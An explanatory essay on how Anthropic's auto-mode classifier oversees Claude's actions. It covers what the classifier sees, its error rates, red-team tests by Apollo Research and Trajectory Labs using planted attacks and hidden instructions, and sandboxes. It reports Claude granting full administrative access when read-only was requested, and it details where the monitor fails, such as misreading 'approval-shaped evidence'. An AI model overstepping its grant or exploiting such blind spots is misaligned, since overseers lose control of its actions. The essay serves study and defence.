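The classifier sees the user's messages and the actions Claude wants to take, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages Claude has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that Claude can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by arguing that the user had implicitly approved. This is a sensible precaution, given how many employees at Twente handed over their keys after hearing a plausible story. Leaving out files and web pages prevents hostile text in them from influencing the decision, but it also means the classifier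 can't tell whether Claude looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up.

Anthropic also tried showing the classifier everything, which made it worse at catching agents that overstepped. When the classifier saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier is instructed to treat a user's words as authorising only what they specify, and anything Claude chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix. The classifier also has more than twenty default rules about what to block, one of which covers searching stored credentials for working tokens.

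Comparing a grant of access with the task can be enough to show that the grant is wrong. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account. That role would have made the billing information readable, so the request would have appeared to succeed. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked the action after its classifier caught the mismatch between the access requested and the access Claude was about to grant.

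Claude can also pass work to other agents, which raises the same problem as a guest who invites another guest. To the second agent, Claude's instructions look as though they came from the user, so they seem authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task against the user's request when Claude hands it over, while that comparison is still possible. It reviews the second agent's actions again when the work comes back.

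The classifier in auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Anthropic calls rules like this hard denials, and an organisation can add its own. They partly fix the problem of authority, because everything else in auto mode depends on the user's consent, and the user may not be the owner. An employer could add a hard denial for logins that belong to other employees, so that a user could no longer get the agent to use one by saying "Just use Priya's".

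Returning to ordinary prompts is a weaker safeguard because it gives the decision back to people who approve 97% of prompts. They may pay more attention to a prompt that appears after several blocks, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they do.

### How often the check is wrong

In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported both false-positive and false-negative rates. The harmless actions in the test came from its employees' real work. The overeager actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic generated the attempted data leaks itself.

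| Type of error | Actions tested | Quick decision only | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an overeager action | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an attempted data leak | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Whether that is worth it depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose ten in every 10,000 actions are overeager. The full check would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless actions, so about one block in six would be justified. The quick decision alone would block nine of the ten, but it would also block about 850 harmless actions, and few programmers would tolerate a check that is right only about once in every hundred blocks.

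The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also includes only actions that somebody had noticed. If unnoticed actions are also harder for the classifier to recognise, the real miss rate is higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user might have approved something similar earlier, or have asked Claude to tidy up a proposed code change without mentioning that this could mean overwriting shared work. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence". People make much the same mistake when they take a pizza box as a sign that a robot is allowed upstairs. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

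Auto mode has improved since then, at least against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting made-up attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

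That figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while making the changes. On a separate set that it hadn't seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier had missed 12% of this set, the improved one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to apply to new attacks. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't report whether the improved classifier also blocks more harmless actions.

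Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, to turn it against its user. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The classifier contributed little to this result. Even with all permission checks off, only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded on average against the newest Claude models. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks designed for the newer ones might succeed more often.

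### Keeping the password out of reach

Willison objects that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, which matters more for an agent that works every day. If the agent tried one such command a week, and each had an independent 11% chance of passing, there would be about a 69% chance of at least one getting through within ten weeks. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

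Sandboxes are useful because they don't depend on the agent's restraint. If the shared folder is outside the sandbox, the agent never finds Priya's password. A sandbox also enforces its limits without interpreting what anyone said, so an old approval can't be mistaken for a new one. For a delivery robot, the equivalent would be a boundary at the building's entrance that its software won't let it cross, even if someone holds the door.

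Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. The agent updating the sales report does need the database, so someone with authority still has to decide which tables it can read and until when. They have to apply the four conditions in advance, but they can do so without the pressure of an agent waiting for an answer.

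A sandbox also can't prevent an agent from misusing the access it is allowed. An agent that may delete jobs on a shared computer can delete the wrong person's job without leaving its sandbox. A classifier that compares the action with the user's request might detect this.

A sandbox and a classifier work well together. Suppose the sandbox makes eight of ten dangerous actions impossible and the classifier misses 17% of the rest. On average, about one dangerous action in 30 would get through, compared with one in six with the classifier alone. The classifier would miss more if the remaining actions were the ones that look most like ordinary work, but the combination should still be much safer than either one alone.

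OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, each have their own computer, and users define what the agents may do, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A separate check runs before a dot acts. For other long-running agents, OpenAI combines sandboxes and automatic review with a separate identity for each agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

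### What refusing costs

An agent that turns down access will sometimes refuse access it could have had. A delivery robot that stays outside a building may deliver cold food, and customers who can't easily come downstairs lose the most. The building's owner can fix this by deciding which robots may enter, but a robot that goes in uninvited takes that decision away from the owner.

In coding, most wrong refusals seem to do little harm. Anthropic says that after a mistaken block, Claude usually needs one extra attempt to find another way. If each retry took a minute, the 40 mistaken blocks in the example above might waste 40 minutes. That seems worthwhile to stop eight actions that could delete or leak something, although the programmer loses the time every week and may never notice that accidents were prevented.

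It is harder to tell how often real refusals are mistaken. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, but mistakes alone could produce that figure. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. The figure therefore doesn't show that auto mode is effective without slowing down legitimate tasks, though Anthropic presents it as evidence of this. Someone would have to review the blocked actions to find out how many should have been blocked.

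Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This suggests that the check takes less time than the prompts it replaces, but the most productive programmers may have been the quickest to switch.

Work stalls for longer when only a person can solve the problem. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight. If an agent needs a new login at 1 a.m. and the administrator starts work at 9 a.m., it has to wait eight hours for an answer. The agent can lose less time by working on something else in the meantime, and it can often avoid the delay by testing its logins before everyone goes home. The model in OpenAI's London example also avoids delays by asking about the budget, the account and the deadline together before it starts.

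OpenAI warns that if an agent's scope is so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, they could get used to confirming everything. The bill-paying agent reduces this risk by paying routine bills without asking. It asks only when bank details have changed, because that is when the answer is most likely to matter.

Refusals can also lead people to choose a less careful agent. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning off permission checks altogether. An employee whose agent won't use Priya's password can paste it in by hand or switch to an agent that will use it without asking. The best way to prevent this is to make proper access quick to get. If the administrator can issue a read-only login in five minutes, hardly anyone will borrow Priya's password.
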